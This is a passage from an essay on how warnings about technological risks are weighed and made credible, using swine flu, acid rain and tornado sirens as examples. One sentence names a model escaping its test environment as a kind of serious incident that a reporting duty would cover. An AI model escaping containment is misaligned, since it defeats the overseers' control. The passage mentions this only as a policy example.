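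The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage or about institutions. Participants can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time and research agencies have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible, and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Researchers could study it by comparing how much committee time and grant money went to present harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic. Some responses avoid this competition for time and money. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would cover both a biased hiring program and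 a model that escapes from its test environment.

### What a warner can do

The experiments with road salt and tokens suggest that people who issue warnings should give a probability. The 1976 memorandum on swine flu gave none. If it had included the advisers' private estimates of 2 to 20 percent, the warning would have looked much less like a blunder when no epidemic came.

A warning stated as a probability is hard to prove wrong, so a careless warner can escape correction. If someone gives ten independent warnings of 10 percent each, there is a 35 percent chance that none comes true, even if the figures are right. With thirty warnings that chance falls to 4 percent, so if none comes true, listeners can fairly conclude that the figures were too high. A weather office issues enough warnings for this check, but hardly anybody issues thirty comparable warnings about technology.

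Technology warnings need a date and a sign that outsiders can look for. We know Ulrich was wrong about the great forests because he put a five-year limit on his forecast. People who issue warnings can make the later parts of a forecast easier to check by saying what should happen first. Someone who expects AI to cause mass break-ins within three years could say how many flaws attackers should be exploiting after one year, and what number would change their mind. Giving separate probabilities for the hazard, its size and its date also helps keep a wrong date from discrediting the rest.

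When the predicted date passes, the warner should say what happened. The Weather Service's silence leaves people to guess why a siren sounded, and some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought forecasters had lied. A short notice that the radar had shown rotation but no funnel reached the ground might persuade them the warning was reasonable, though none of these studies tested that. A correction will give opponents something to quote, but if warners don't say which part of the forecast was wrong, critics may say all of it was, as they did with acid rain.
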